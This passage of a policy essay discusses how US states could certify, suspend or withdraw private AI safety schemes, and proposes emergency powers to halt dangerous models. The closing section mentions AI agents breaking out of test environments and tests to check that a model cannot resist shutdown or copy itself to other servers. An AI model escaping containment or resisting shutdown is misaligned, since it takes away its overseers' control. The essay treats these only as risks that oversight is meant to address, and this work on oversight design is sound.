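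The existing Illinois clause is of little help. The agency must update its guidance if a federal document no longer qualifies, but the act sets no notice period. A developer's declaration also lasts until the developer revokes it, so the developer's legal status is unclear if the state stops recognizing the document and the developer does nothing.

A certificate can make withdrawal less drastic by setting the terms in advance. The statute should apply again automatically when the certificate ends, without a new law or a separate order for each developer. Notice periods can vary with the duty. A developer can start sending incident reports to the state the next day, but it might need 30 days to publish a framework that meets the statute and six months or more to get an audit. During those months, the scheme's audit rules should continue to bind the developer, because otherwise it would have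 no audit duty.

The regulator should also be able to suspend part of a certificate. If the scheme's audits are poor but its outside tests are good, participants could go back to the Illinois audit and keep the tests. If the operator has stopped disciplining anyone, the regulator could bar new participants and give the operator 90 days to clear its open cases. These threats are credible because carrying them out wouldn't put the whole industry in breach of the law.

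Participants have to be able to return to complying with the statute directly if a certificate is suspended or withdrawn. Each could keep on file a framework that meets the statute, and the state could keep its reporting system running even when few companies use it. An annual drill, in which one participant files a mock report directly with the state, would be a simple way to check whether the system still works.

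If a certificate has an expiry date, the operator has to earn a renewal, and the regulator doesn't have to spend years gathering enough evidence to withdraw it. A proposed California ballot initiative would have a commission issue certifications for one year at a time, with power to modify or revoke them, according to a summary by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. A year seems too short to collect much evidence about a scheme, and developers need some certainty before they rebuild their procedures around it. Two or three years would be a fair compromise, with the renewal decision due six months before the certificate expires so that participants have time to prepare.

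The legal requirements that a scheme is compared with can also expire. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the federal audit and transparency duties and the bar on state laws about AI development would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers could move from federal rules back to state ones in a single day, though they would know the date in advance.

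States would need to coordinate too. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. If all three had certified the same scheme and one found that its operator was ignoring breaches, the other two should hear about it before their own certificates came up for renewal.

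### Stopping a dangerous model

Withdrawing a certificate changes which rules a developer has to follow, but it doesn't shut down any models. If a model is attacking a power grid, a notice that the Illinois audit requirement will apply again in six months won't stop the attack.

The California report proposes a separate power for such cases. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened.

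The developer would be the first to act to contain a problem, and the state would step in if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. According to Al Bayan's account of the report, developers would work with their cloud computing suppliers to prepare containment plans for stopping training, disabling AI agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

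California has no such power yet. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, then asked for recommendations on one in September 2026 after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". Zweifel-Keegan points out that the federal draft gives no agency a veto over new models before release.

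An emergency order could itself do harm, because hospitals and banks may depend on the model and an official who has to decide within hours will sometimes be wrong. Orders should therefore be limited and open to fast challenge before a judge, but they should still apply to participants in a certified scheme. A certificate is based on how a scheme usually performs, and an emergency is evidence that something unusual has happened.

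A scheme could still make the power safer to use. Its verifiers could test each participant's shutdown plan during their ordinary work and find out which customers would need a replacement service first. The regulator would then know whether it could block one dangerous function or would have to stop the whole model.

Even a well-tested plan works only on computers that the developer or its suppliers control. The California report notes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, an order to the developer won't delete the copies. The scheme's outside tests of those models therefore have to happen before release, and the regulator should treat skipping one as much more serious than filing a report late.
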